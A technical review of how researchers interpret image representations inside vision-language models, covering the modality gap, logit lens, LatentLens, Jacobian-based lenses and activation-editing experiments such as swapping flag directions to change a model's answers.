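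### Does a shared tokenizer remove the gap?

The results for Chameleon and Emu3 seem to contradict the argument by Li and colleagues that a shared vocabulary prevents a gap, since they name both models as examples of that design. But the two groups measure different things. Li and colleagues divide the distance between the averages c of modalities A and B by the typical spread σ within them:

Δ = ‖c_A − c_B‖ / √((σ_A² + σ_B²)/2)

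Serra and colleagues report the cosine similarity between individual image and text vectors. Suppose the image vectors are (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the text vectors are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both averages are (0, 0), so Δ is zero, yet every image vector has a cosine similarity of zero with every text vector. Chameleon's low cosines therefore do not prove that Δ is large, and the modalities could occupy separate regions even if Δ were zero. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also warns that averages can coincide even when matching pairs are not aligned.

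The proof also doesn't fully support the claim. It assumes that the embeddings of all vocabulary items start as random draws from one distribution, so the average image-code embedding and the average word embedding converge as the vocabulary grows. But training changes the embeddings, and the proof doesn't show that the two averages stay close during training.

For the later layers, the proof treats a layer's output for the average vector as the average of its outputs for the individual vectors. This is correct for linear maps but not in general. For example, the average of −1 and 1 is 0, which squares to 0, but the average of their squares is 1.

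Li and colleagues added 15,625 codes for short stretches of DNA to the vocabulary of Qwen3-1.7B, an already trained text model, and trained it further. DNA and text vectors overlapped almost completely at the middle layer, while in models with a separate DNA encoder they formed distinct clusters. The measurements used only the two directions in which the vectors varied most, so they could have missed separation in other directions. In Chameleon and Emu3, image and text vectors form separate clusters, which is direct evidence that a shared vocabulary does not by itself mix them.

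### What subtracting the averages leaves behind

In the simplest kind of gap, each modality adds a constant vector to everything it represents. Take four vectors:

| | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (3, 1, 0) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Text | (−3, 1, 0) | (−3, 0, 1) |

The large first number marks the modality, and the other two mark the animal. The picture of the dog has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the picture of the cat but −0.8 with the word "dog", so raw similarity groups the vectors by modality. The dog picture's similarity to the word "cat" is even lower, at −0.9, so a search restricted to words still finds "dog".

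The average image vector is (3, 0.5, 0.5) and the average text vector is (−3, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting each average from the vectors of its own modality gives (0, 0.5, −0.5) for both the picture of the dog and the word "dog", and (0, −0.5, 0.5) for both the picture of the cat and the word "cat". The cosine similarity between the two dog vectors is now 1. Some methods for reading image vectors subtract an average image for a similar reason.

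In real models, the gap between image and text vectors is more than a constant offset. Suppose a fourth number represents how tightly a picture is cropped. It is 1 for half the pictures of each animal, −1 for the other half, and 0 for all words. Its average is zero in both modalities, so subtracting the averages doesn't change it. The cosine similarity between a dog picture and the word "dog" is then only 0.58. To make the two match, one has to remove the whole direction that encodes cropping.

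Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found this kind of structure in six CLIP-style models. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each vector from a small number of learned features. To separate shared features from modality-specific ones, they assumed that a truly shared feature is equally strong on average in both modalities:

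average of (feature strength)² over images = average of (feature strength)² over texts

A small term in the training loss favoured features that respond similarly to a picture and its caption. The term might have created shared features where none existed, so the researchers first tried the method on artificial data. There, the term helped the method recover features that were identical in the two modalities, and it made no difference when the data had no such features.

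In the six models, most features were moderately strong and active for both images and text. A few very strong features belonged to one modality and behaved much like the constant in the example. Other single-modality features varied from item to item, with some responding to badly cropped pictures and others to patterns of names in text.

Shared and modality-specific content can coexist because they lie in different directions. Write an image vector as s + a and a text vector as t + b, where s and t are the shared parts and a and b are specific to images and text. If a and b are at right angles to each other and to the shared directions, then

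(s + a)·(t + b) = s·t

The modality-specific parts place the vectors in different regions, but they drop out when the model compares a picture with a caption.

Dhimoïla and colleagues tested this by deleting the single-modality features. They measured the distance from each image and each caption to its tenth-nearest image. After the deletion, the distances for images and captions were nearly the same, whereas shifting the image and caption averages together left them clearly different. On the study's measure, the loss in retrieval performance from deleting the features was 0.021 or less in five of the six models. It was 0.125 in the other, a version of CLIP (ViT-B/32), so the division between single-modality and shared features was less clean in that model.

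This helps explain why cruder repairs have given mixed results. Schrodi and colleagues found that two of the numbers in CLIP's vectors are enough to tell images from text, but accuracy fell when they set the numbers that best separate the two to zero. Those numbers probably contain shared content too, since a feature need not line up with a single coordinate. Chowers and colleagues shifted text vectors towards the images only along directions in which the text vectors do not vary. Accuracy stayed the same, and the model's choices became more stable under noise. So a carefully chosen shift can be useful even if the two distributions remain distinct.

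Separating shared content from modality-specific content also makes it possible to edit a representation. Adding the text vector for "is not red but blue" to the image vector of a ruby should give the image vector of a sapphire, but the sum includes text-specific content and lies away from the vectors of real images. When Dhimoïla and colleagues added only the phrase's shared features, the result was closer to the image vectors in all six models.

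The analysis applies to vectors rebuilt by the autoencoder, which captured 74 to 89 per cent of the variation in the originals. It also covers only models with two separate encoders trained with a contrastive loss. A language model that processes image and text tokens in the same layers has a different training objective, and its image vectors may not divide in the same way.

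## Reading image tokens as words

Methods for describing image vectors in words rank the candidates by similarity and return the closest ones, however distant they are. They can therefore work even when a modality gap separates image vectors from text vectors.

### One procedure, three sets of reference vectors

Krojer and colleagues treat these methods as a single procedure. A researcher takes an internal vector h and a collection of reference vectors, each with a label. The procedure scores h against every reference vector, keeps the k highest scores and returns their labels. The methods differ in what they use as references and how they score them. Leaving out some rescaling, the scores are:

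embedding lens: sⱼ = cos(h, eⱼ)

logit lens: sⱼ = h · uⱼ

LatentLens: sⱼ = cos(h, rⱼ)

Here eⱼ and uⱼ are the vectors for vocabulary item j in the embedding and unembedding matrices. Each rⱼ is the vector of one word in a real sentence, taken from some layer of the model. LatentLens can therefore hold many vectors for "neck", including one from a sentence about an ostrich and one from a sentence about a guitar.

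Suppose a patch of ostrich neck has the vector h = (3, 4), and the vocabulary consists of "neck", "pole" and "lace". With invented reference vectors, the three methods give three answers:

| Method | Reference vectors | Scores | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding lens | neck (1, 0); pole (0, 1); lace (−1, 0) | 0.6; 0.8; −0.6 | pole |
| Logit lens | neck (1, 0); pole (0, 1); lace (2, 1) | 3; 4; 10 | lace |
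| LatentLens | neck, in "an ostrich with a long neck" (1, 1); neck, in "a guitar with a broken neck" (1, −1); pole, in "a flag on a pole" (−1, 1) | 0.99; −0.14; 0.14 | neck, of an ostrich |

The unembedding matrix gives "lace" because it ranks possible next tokens, and "neck" followed by "lace" makes "necklace". All three rows use the same vector h, so one method's failure to find "neck" does not show that h lacks the information.

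### The semantic hub hypothesis

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case that models translate their inputs into something like language. They propose that the middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether they are English, Chinese, code, pictures or sound. They named the hypothesis after a theory that a central hub in the brain integrates information from the senses. They also argue that a model's dominant language, usually English, anchors the shared space, so researchers can use the logit lens to partly describe it in English words.

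They tested the two claims separately. The first requires matching inputs to be more similar than mismatched ones:

sim(picture, its caption) > sim(picture, another caption)

The second requires the logit lens to favour an English continuation over the one in the language or format of the input:

p(English word | h) > p(actual next token | h)

When Llama-3 processed 1,000 passages of Chinese, neither the next Chinese token nor its English translation scored above chance in the early layers. From about layer 17 until layer 31 of 32, the English translation was more probable than the Chinese token. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, English text instead produced middle-layer vectors closer to Chinese words. At commas in Python lists, the middle layers of Llama-2 favoured "and", which might follow a comma in an English list.

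The results for pictures are weaker. In LLaVA and Chameleon, pictures were more similar to their own captions than to other captions. But this test only compares similarities, so a model can pass it even if its image and text vectors are far apart, as Chameleon's are.

Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to LLaVA's patches from plain red, green, blue and black pictures. At best, the top word was the right colour for just over 20 per cent of patches. The prompt may have raised this figure, because it asked about the colour before the picture appeared and the image positions could draw on the question. With photographs, LLaVA's patches matched the labels of the objects they covered much better than they matched random labels. In Chameleon this was true at only one middle layer, and the difference was not statistically significant.

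To test whether models use the shared space, the researchers altered vectors inside it. In sums such as "4=1+3", they shifted Llama's vector at the plus sign by the difference between the internal vectors for a smaller number and the original one. At the strongest settings, the model wrote the smaller number followed by "+1", which kept the sum correct, in more than 90 per cent of cases.

For pictures, they showed Chameleon two colours side by side. From a chosen layer onwards, they replaced the vectors of one colour's patches with the unembedding vector of a third colour's name minus that of the old colour's name. They then asked which two colours the picture contained. They counted a success only if the model named both the new colour and the unchanged one, which ruled out a general bias towards the new word. At the best layer, the success rate was above 80 per cent.

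Chameleon's later layers can therefore use a word's direction when someone inserts it at an image position. This does not show that Chameleon's own image vectors normally resemble word directions, and the poor match between its patches and their labels suggests that they mostly do not.

### Image patches under the logit lens

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, were among the first to apply the logit lens to individual image patches. They tested LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs, using the layer that gave the best result for each one. On average, the top word named the object for 23.7 per cent of the patches that covered it. The figure for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5 per cent. Some words were more specific than the object's name, such as "diam", probably the start of "diamond", on a patterned sweater.

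The researchers were surprised that the method worked without any training targets at the image positions. Numbers that might have been object counts appeared at background positions and remained after the researchers removed the visual information there, which they saw as a reason for caution. They suspected the numbers came from the language model's own processing.

The best layers were late ones in both models. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) likewise reports that patches of a plate in LLaVA yielded "plate", "white" and "round" only from the middle layers onwards. One explanation is that the language model gradually turns image vectors into words. Fan and colleagues point out that the logit lens cannot show whether a meaning came from the encoder or whether the language model added it later. Another is that the unembedding matrix is a poor reference for early layers, because the model uses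 it only after the last layer.

### LatentLens

Krojer and colleagues designed LatentLens to avoid that mismatch. They took 2.99 million short descriptions of parts of photographs, such as "multiple cows standing in a field", and ran them through the language model they were studying. They stored up to 20 vectors for every vocabulary item at each of eight layers. An image vector from one layer can match a text vector from any of the eight.

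The researchers tested 15 multimodal models. Nine paired one of three language models (OLMo-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B) with one of three vision encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2), and in these they trained only the connector. The other six were published models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

For each lens, model and layer, GPT-5 judged the five best words for each of 100 patches. It received the whole picture with a red box around the patch and its eight neighbours. A word matched if it named something visible in the box, described a related idea, or named something elsewhere in the picture. If any of the five words matched, the patch counted as interpretable.

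The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves to check the judge. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority in 84.4 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts such a figure for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.68, which implies that about 51 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. The judge is good enough for comparing methods, but it will often be wrong about individual patches.

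Averaged over all models and layers, 68 per cent of image vectors were interpretable with LatentLens, 32 per cent with the embedding lens and 24 per cent with the logit lens. For four of the nine purpose-built models, the researchers also tried the tuned lens, which learns a correction for each layer before applying the unembedding matrix. It helped in only one:

| Model | Logit lens | Tuned lens | LatentLens |
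|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B with SigLIP | 7.1% | 8.9% | 62.3% |
| Llama3-8B with DINOv2 | 7.2% | 6.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2-7B with SigLIP | 10.8% | 7.4% | 74.3% |
| OLMo-7B with CLIP | 34.3% | 25.2% | 72.3% |

In almost all of the nine models, LatentLens found interpretable words for 60 to 85 per cent of patches at every layer, including the first. With the logit lens, the share was below 25 per cent in the early layers and rose steeply later in most models. The logit lens itself therefore produces much of the apparent translation of patches into words at later layers.

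In a picture of written words, LatentLens returned "couch" for a patch showing that word, while the logit lens returned "es" and "potato", which could each follow it, as in "couches" and "couch potato". The model seems to have treated the patch much like the word in ordinary text and begun to predict what comes next, so the logit lens returned those predictions instead of the patch's content.

The DINOv2 encoder learned from pictures without captions or labels, yet its vectors were about as interpretable as those of CLIP and SigLIP. However, models using it wrote much worse captions. The captions averaged 4.4 on a ten-point scale, against 6.8 for models using the other two encoders. As with BEIT, the vectors may convey only the general kind of thing in the picture, such as "bird" for an ostrich, which would still count as a match.

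### The Mid-Layer Leap

Krojer and colleagues found that image vectors at the model's input most resembled text vectors from the middle of the language model, often from layer 8 or 16, rather than those at the input. They call this the Mid-Layer Leap. It also appeared in the six published models, although in Qwen2-VL-7B the closest text vectors came from layer 4.

The likely reason is that a word enters the language model without context, whereas the vision encoder has already combined each patch with the rest of the picture. In the purpose-built models, text vectors changed quickly, and their cosine similarity to their starting point often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Image vectors often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers. This fits Fan and colleagues' late-entry experiment. However, image vectors did best there when they entered at layer 4 or 5, so an image vector that resembles text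 from layer 8 or 16 is not necessarily best introduced at that depth.

The resemblance also depends on what the connector learns to do. Krojer and colleagues tested variants of the model that joined OLMo to CLIP, for which LatentLens found 72.3 per cent of vectors interpretable. Using a purely linear connector or training on one-sentence captions made almost no difference. When they trained the connector only to say whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share fell by 34 percentage points. None of the five nearest words matched those of the original model, and the words that still counted as interpretable were generic ones such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Captioning thus seems to give image vectors recognisable words as neighbours, though a model can learn to use pictures for a narrower task without this happening.

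### Hub neighbours

LatentLens worked less well on two of the larger published models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B, where it found only 33 to 35 per cent of vectors interpretable, compared with 55 to 86 per cent in the other four. The largest model, Molmo-72B, reached 78 per cent, so the lower figures don't show that larger models generally keep images in a less word-like form.

In November 2026 Krojer and colleagues added an update that traces the low scores to hub neighbours, which have nothing to do with the semantic hub. These are a few text vectors that come out as the nearest neighbours of most image vectors, whatever the picture shows. A small example shows how this can happen:

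| Vector | Coordinates |
|---|---|
| Image patch of a neck | (10, 1) |
| Image patch of a wing | (10, −1) |
| Text "neck" | (1, 1) |
| Text "wing" | (1, −1) |
| Text "the" | (1, 0) |

All image vectors share the large first coordinate, which makes "the" the best match for both patches, with a cosine similarity of 0.995, while the right words reach only 0.77. If we subtract the average image vector, (10, 0), from the image vectors and the average text vector, (1, 0), from the text vectors, the neck patch and the word "neck" both become (0, 1). The wing patch and the word "wing" both become (0, −1), and "the" becomes (0, 0), which has no direction.

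The correction in the update goes one step further and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, separately for images and text:

z = (value − average) / standard deviation

With this correction, the share of interpretable vectors stayed between roughly 50 and 80 per cent across all layers in the two large models and in Qwen2-VL-7B. The judge and the pictures had not changed, so the original low scores were mostly due to the method.

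The logit lens has a similar problem. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that in late layers the lens matched image patches mainly to commas, articles and prepositions. After directions common to text in general were removed, the top words included "bench" and "refrigerator".

Hub neighbours might also affect the Mid-Layer Leap. For Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest text vectors came from layer 16 regardless of the image vector's layer, and a few hubs at layer 16 could produce that pattern. Krojer and colleagues found no systematic sign that a few extreme coordinates dominated the similarities, but hubs can arise without extreme coordinates.

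### What a match proves

Krojer and colleagues found that for about two-thirds of image vectors, at least one of the five nearest words is related to the picture. This supports a more modest claim than the one in their plain-language summary, which says that they expected a language model to make sense of images only by "translating" them into meaningful words, and that "our hypothesis proved correct".

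This is a lenient standard. If each of five words had a 20 per cent chance of being relevant, and the chances were independent, the probability of at least one match would be

1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

so a score of 68 per cent is possible even if only one word in five is relevant. The judge's instructions were generous too, since an "abstract" match included anything related to the region or the whole image. In the model trained only to say "top" or "bottom", 38 per cent of vectors still passed, on words such as "background".

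The judge's leniency alone does not explain the results. When the connector had been trained on only 800 captioned pictures, about 12 per cent of vectors passed, which is a rough estimate of how often matches occur by chance. The judge also applied the same rule to all three lenses, so the advantage of LatentLens is real. But the absolute pass rate is a poor measure of how much of a patch the words capture.

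Stricter criteria give much lower numbers. For LLaVA-1.5, Krojer and colleagues report an average of 55 to 62 per cent with LatentLens, whereas Fan and colleagues, who required the name of the labelled object, found it for only about 10 per cent of patches even after the seventh layer. The two studies also used different reference vectors, so the gap between their figures does not measure how much better LatentLens is.

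The reference sentences also limit which words LatentLens can find. They describe regions of photographs, mostly by naming things. Nouns made up 45 to 50 per cent of the nearest words. Colour words made up 5 to 6 per cent in the early layers and about 3 per cent in the late ones, and shape and texture words each made up less than 1 per cent. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that the high share of nouns may come partly from the reference sentences. A patch vector might encode the exact curve of a neck or the texture of its skin, but LatentLens can show this only if a description mentions it.

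Even the nearest word may be far away. At layer 16, the similarity between an image vector and its nearest text vector in some models clustered around two values, one between 0.15 and 0.2 and the other between 0.35 and 0.4. The squared cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along another vector's direction. For a similarity of 0.4 this is

0.4² = 0.16

so 84 per cent of the squared length lies in directions that the nearest word leaves out. Part of that may be the constant offset between images and text. In a space of several thousand dimensions, 0.4 is also far above what two random directions would give. The word is therefore a real clue to the content of the vector, but it is not a full description.

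### Editing an image through its words

Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content that LatentLens finds affects the model's answers. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) tested this with a different lens in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They began with how models read text in images. An attention step has many parallel units, called heads, that each copy certain information from one position to another. They identified the 10 per cent of heads that contributed most to transcribing a written word. When they replaced the output of those heads with its average, the models could no longer read the text.

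The same heads also convey content that is not writing. When the researchers forced them to attend to a patch of a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". The effect of a head on a vector that it copies is a matrix, so the researchers added up the matrices of all the selected heads to get a single matrix L. Their verbalization lens applies L to an image vector and then uses the logit lens:

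s = U(Lh)

where U is the unembedding matrix. This gave recognisable words from the model's input onwards, where the logit lens alone gave mostly noise. On LLaVA-NeXT-34B, the lens scored 40.5 percentage points higher than LatentLens did without its later correction for hub neighbours. On the other models, the two were about equal.

An approximate inverse of L turns a word back into a direction in the space of image vectors. To replace one object with another, the researchers measured how much of the old object's direction an image vector contained, removed that amount and added the new direction:

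λ = (h · v_old) / ‖v_old‖²

new h = h − λv_old + αλv_new

They applied this edit at every image position and every layer. Where the old object is absent, λ is close to zero and the vector hardly changes. On 256 photographs, these edits changed the object in the models' descriptions more effectively than edits with unembedding vectors alone, and left most other details unchanged.

In one example, the researchers replaced "tractor" with "revolver". Qwen3-VL-8B then described a revolver "creatively modified to resemble a full-sized, classic car", because the wheels, number plate and driver were still represented. When they turned an ant into an iPod, the iPod kept the ant's reddish-brown colour. The model evidently uses the word-like direction to identify an object, while colour, parts and surroundings depend on something this edit does not change.

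The new object usually had to be added more strongly than the old one had been present, and the published examples use an α of 4 or 5. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the edit may leave traces of the old object, which the new one has to override. They made these edits only in Qwen3-VL models, so it is unclear whether the directions a lens finds have this effect in other designs.

### Training patches to be readable

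One can also train a model so that the logit lens works on it. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, used photographs in which a box marks the position of each named object. For an object with the name v, their additional loss is

loss = −average inside the box of log p(v | h) − average outside the box of log(1 − p(v | h))

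where p(v | h) is the probability that the logit lens gives to v at a patch in the last layer. For the ostrich photograph, training would raise the probability of "ostrich" at the bird's patches and lower it everywhere else. The researchers multiplied this loss by 0.5 and added it to the usual loss for predicting text.

They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL with and without the additional loss. To see how well the logit lens located objects, they divided the average probability of an object's name inside its box by the average over the whole picture. The additional loss roughly tripled this ratio. Its effect on other measures varied:

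| Test | LLaVA-1.5, without | LLaVA-1.5, with | Qwen2.5-VL, without | Qwen2.5-VL, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining a described object (overlap, %) | 61.2 | 67.8 | 65.1 | 71.2 |
| Saying whether an object is present (% correct) | 90.0 | 92.4 | 90.5 | 93.9 |
| Pointing to an object (median error, pixels) | 12.95 | 9.21 | 6.95 | 6.30 |
| General questions, VQAv2 (score) | 78.9 | 79.0 | 80.6 | 80.9 |

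The researchers obtained the outlines in the first row from the logit lens, so that gain mainly shows that the model learned what the additional loss trained it to do. The improvement in the pointing test is better evidence of a change in behaviour, because the model had to write out coordinates for kinds of object that were not in its training data. Some of that improvement may still come from the extra information in the boxes. Separating this effect from that of attaching words to patches would require a comparison that used the same boxes without attaching the words.

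After such training, "ostrich" is expected at the bird's patches, so finding it there is no longer a discovery about the model. The loss also sets no target for content that the labels leave out. Scores on general questions rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, which suggests that the models could already use most of the visual content those questions required, even where it could not be read as words with the logit lens.

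## Visual content the model is ready to put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks words by how much an internal vector tends to make the model say them, either at once or later in the text. Unlike the logit lens and LatentLens, it takes account of what the remaining layers will do with the vector.

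### From a small change to a list of words

Suppose one slightly changes a single number in the vector at position t. The later layers pass the change on, so the final vectors at position t and at later positions shift a little too. A Jacobian matrix lists how strongly each number in a final vector responds to each number in the original one:

∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, with t′ ≥ t

In any one prompt, this matrix mixes what a vector usually does with what it happens to do there. If the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a component for "spider" pushes the model towards "8". In most other texts it would not, but it would still make the word "spider" more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore averaged the matrices over positions and over 1,000 text prompts:

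J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t

Each layer has its own J. To read a vector, one multiplies it by J and then applies the model's ordinary output step:

lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, U is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The logit lens is the same formula without J. Suppose the unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat", and the remaining layers swap the two numbers of every vector. The model will then turn the vector (0, 1) into (1, 0) and output "dog". For the vector (0, 1), the J-lens also gives "dog" because J contains the swap, while the logit lens gives "cat".

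In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the study, the J-lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last layers and diverge earlier. For a question with an unstated intermediate step, the J-lens produced "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also produced "Mars" and "red", but it produced fragments such as "vah" in earlier layers.

The J-lens gives meaningful words from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model's layers. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly show the next word. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether the early layers contain nothing the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to detect such content there.

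### The J-space

The J-lens also gives every vocabulary item w a direction at each layer:

v_w = Jᵀu_w

where u_w is the item's unembedding vector. Adding a little of v_w to an internal vector raises the score of w, on average over contexts. Because the vocabulary has more items than a vector has numbers, one can usually build any vector from enough of these directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the vectors of the form

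a₁v₁ + … + a_k v_k, with every a ≥ 0

where k is usually at most 25. If "dog" is (1, 0) and "red" is (0, 1), then (2, 1) is in the J-space for k = 2, as two parts "dog" and one part "red". The vector (2, −1) is not, because it would need a negative amount of "red".

In the middle layers, about 25 word directions typically contribute more to a vector than random directions would. Together they explain at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors beyond what the same number of random directions explains.

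The J-space part of the model's internal vectors is small but has a large effect on what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the internal vector for each item into its J-space part, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the rest. When they swapped the J-space parts of two items, the new item was among Claude's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest at the same strength.

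The directions also affect unstated reasoning steps. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction in the question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked in 70 per cent of trials across 50 similar questions.

Almost all of this evidence comes from text. The paper introduces one example prompt as an image of a face, but an appendix calls it an "ASCII-face", which suggests a face drawn with typed characters. The J-lens gave a coherent series of words for it, while the logit lens gave mostly noise. The example shows the model recognising a picture in the layout of characters, but it does not test vectors from an image encoder.

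### One lens for the encoder and one for the language model

In *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, Huang and Wang (2026) extended the method to photographs. Their Multimodal Concept Lens consists of two J-lenses, one for the image encoder and one for the language model. They tested it mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B.

For the encoder, they measured how a small change in a patch vector alters the language model's final vectors at text positions:

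J_encoder = average over patches and examples of Σ_q ∂h_final,q / ∂h_patch

where q runs over the text positions. The derivative passes through the connector and the whole language model, so the lens can assign words to encoder vectors even though these have a different length and different coordinates. It does not follow that the encoder represents anything as words. A word at the top of the list means that the rest of the system tends to turn such a vector into that word.

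Huang and Wang made two changes to the lens for the language model. Image positions usually far outnumber text positions and would dominate a plain average, so they gave equal weight to three groups: image positions, text positions and the markers that structure the prompt. They also measured effects only on final vectors at text positions, because the model produces no output at image positions.

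### Why an average image has to be subtracted

Applied directly to image vectors, the lens has a problem like LatentLens's hub neighbours: much the same words come first for every picture, among them "photo" and "image". Huang and Wang attribute this to a large component that all image vectors share. Suppose that the direction for "dog" is (1, 0), the direction for "photo" is (0, 1), and a picture of a dog has the vector (1, 3). The scores are 1 for "dog" and 3 for "photo", so "photo" wins. If the average over many ordinary photographs is (0.2, 3), subtracting it leaves

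(1, 3) − (0.2, 3) = (0.8, 0)

and "dog" wins by 0.8 to 0.

Huang and Wang tested this correction on 128 pictures of 32 kinds of object, without asking the model a question. They averaged the vectors at all image positions in a late layer of the language model and checked whether the object's name was among the top ten words. The name appeared there for 0.8 per cent of the pictures without the subtraction and 69.5 per cent with it.

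The correction does not improve every readout. When the researchers read each image position separately and kept each word's highest score, subtracting the average lowered the rate from 6.3 to 1.6 per cent. This may be because many patches are close to the average, so subtracting it leaves a short, mostly random remainder, which normalisation then scales up.

Even where the correction works, the words describe how a picture differs from an average photograph. The readout leaves out what most photographs have in common, although the model may still use that information.

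With the average subtracted, object names became easier to read towards the end of the encoder and stayed about as readable through the connector. They became harder to read in the first layers of the language model, then easier again, and in later layers were more readable than in the encoder. The content cannot have been lost in between, so the dip must come from the form of the vectors or from the lens, which also works poorly on text in early layers.

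The encoder lens can also produce a map of a picture. Huang and Wang chose a list of object names and labelled each patch with the name that scored highest. In a photograph of a desk, the area of a plant pot was labelled "cup" at layer 18 of the encoder and "plant" at layer 25. With a list of colours for a kitchen scene, "yellow" appeared on a banana and "blue" on a bowl, whereas names of materials were more scattered. Huang and Wang left a patch blank only if its best word ranked below 10,000th in the whole vocabulary, so a patch's label may be far from the top of the full ranking.

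### Readouts that change with the question

Image positions that come before a question cannot reflect it, so Huang and Wang looked for the question's influence at the last position before the answer. They picked three objects in each of 100 scenes and wrote a question about each object, identifying it by colour, position or surroundings without naming it.

A scene counted as a success at a given layer only if the requested object ranked above the other two under all three questions. A lens readout that ignored the question would always put the same object first and never succeed. The success rate was close to zero in the early layers and rose sharply in later ones. The rise was much smaller when the researchers replaced the scene with a plain grey image, so the wording of the questions accounts for only a little of it.

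One picture showed a blue cup on the left and a yellow book on the right. A question about the object on the left made "cup" more readable than "book". It also made "blue" more readable across many layers, although the question did not ask about colour. When the researchers told the model to ignore the book and name the other object, "book" was less readable than when they asked about the cup directly. The model answered "cup" both times, so this difference appeared only in the readout.

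Names can also become readable well before the model writes them. While Qwen3-VL was describing a kite, a cat and a suitcase in order, "suitcase" was already highly readable when the model had got only as far as "green" and then "vintage".

The same broad pattern appeared in nine models from three families, Qwen3-VL, DeepSeek-VL2 and Gemma 3. Huang and Wang place the rise in a "workspace" of middle and late layers, by analogy with a theory of consciousness in which selected information becomes available to many processes at once. But they set the workspace's boundaries by hand, partly from the same kinds of readout, so finding the rise within those boundaries is not independent evidence that a workspace exists.

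Huang and Wang also followed this one example, the cup and the book, through the training of a connector between CLIP and Gemma 2, both of which stayed frozen. Both names became easier to read early on, but "book" ranked higher whichever object the question asked about. The correct name reliably ranked higher only after more than 1,000 training steps. Because Gemma 2 never changed, the improvement must have come from the vectors it received.

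### Why one visual concept spreads over several words

When a text mentions a bicycle, the word enters the model as its own token, but a photograph of a bicycle contains no such token. The photograph shows wheels, handlebars and perhaps a rider on a road, and its caption might say "bicycle", "bike" or "cyclist". Huang and Wang therefore expected visual concepts to spread over more word directions than concepts that enter as text.

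They looked for these directions in two ways. The first was to list the name along with its other spellings, related forms and translations. For the Canadian flag, "Canada", its Chinese translation and "Canadian" were all among the top ten words just before the answer.

The second was to rebuild the internal vector from word directions. They subtracted the average vector for other countries, then repeatedly added the word direction that best matched the remainder and refitted the weights of all the words chosen so far. In the rebuilt vector for Canada, the three largest weights were 42.1 for "Canada", 40.7 for "Canadian" and 22.6 for "maple". Yet "maple" ranked only 116th in the ordinary readout, so a list of the top words would have missed it. Its weight may reflect the leaf on the flag as well as the idea of Canada.

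### Swapping Canada for Australia

To test whether the model uses these directions, Huang and Wang gave Qwen3-VL-8B a Canadian flag and asked for the country's capital. They also ran the model on an Australian flag with the same question. In the Canadian run, they then replaced only the part of each vector that lay along the chosen directions for the two countries:

new h = (I − P)h_Canada + P h_Australia

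P keeps the part of a vector that combinations of the chosen directions can produce, and I − P keeps the rest. If the model works out the capital from the country, the answer should change from Ottawa to Canberra.

| Change to the Canadian run | "Which country?" | "What is its capital?" |
|---|---|---|
| None | Canada | Ottawa |
| Strengths of the two country names exchanged | Australia | Ottawa |
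| Part along up to 25 directions per country replaced | Australia | Canberra |

A repeat of the test used pairs drawn from 50 flags. Replacing only the part of the vector along the country names changed nearly every answer about the country. For capitals, the choice of directions mattered much more. Using five directions per country, chosen by rebuilding the vector, changed nearly every answer to the new capital. Using the broadest set of name forms, with about eight directions per country, changed fewer than half, so the number of directions does not explain the effect.

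The edit may carry the answer over directly from the Australian run. In the late layers of that run, the vectors already contain "Canberra", and some of that content may lie along the directions for Australia. Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals when they chose the directions. This reduces the problem but may not remove it, because word directions overlap and the edit covered every layer of the language model. The simpler exchange of two country names uses nothing from a second run, but in the example it left the capital as Ottawa.

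The same directions also affect other answers. When Huang and Wang replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital changed from Dublin to Tunis and the currency code from EUR to TND, but the internet domain and the calling code did not change to the Tunisian ones. Across seven kinds of question and 51 pairs of flags, larger sets of directions changed most answers to the new country's, though calling codes were the least reliable. As a control, they replaced the whole vector, which succeeded every time.

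A further test compared each flag with a plain grey image. The researchers copied the part of the activations along the country directions from the flag run into the grey run, to see whether this would produce the right capital. They also copied the same part from the grey run into the flag run, to see whether the right answer depended on it. With up to 35 directions per country, the first swap restored about 85 per cent of the answers. But only 15 per cent of the cases passed both tests, because the second swap seldom made the answer wrong.

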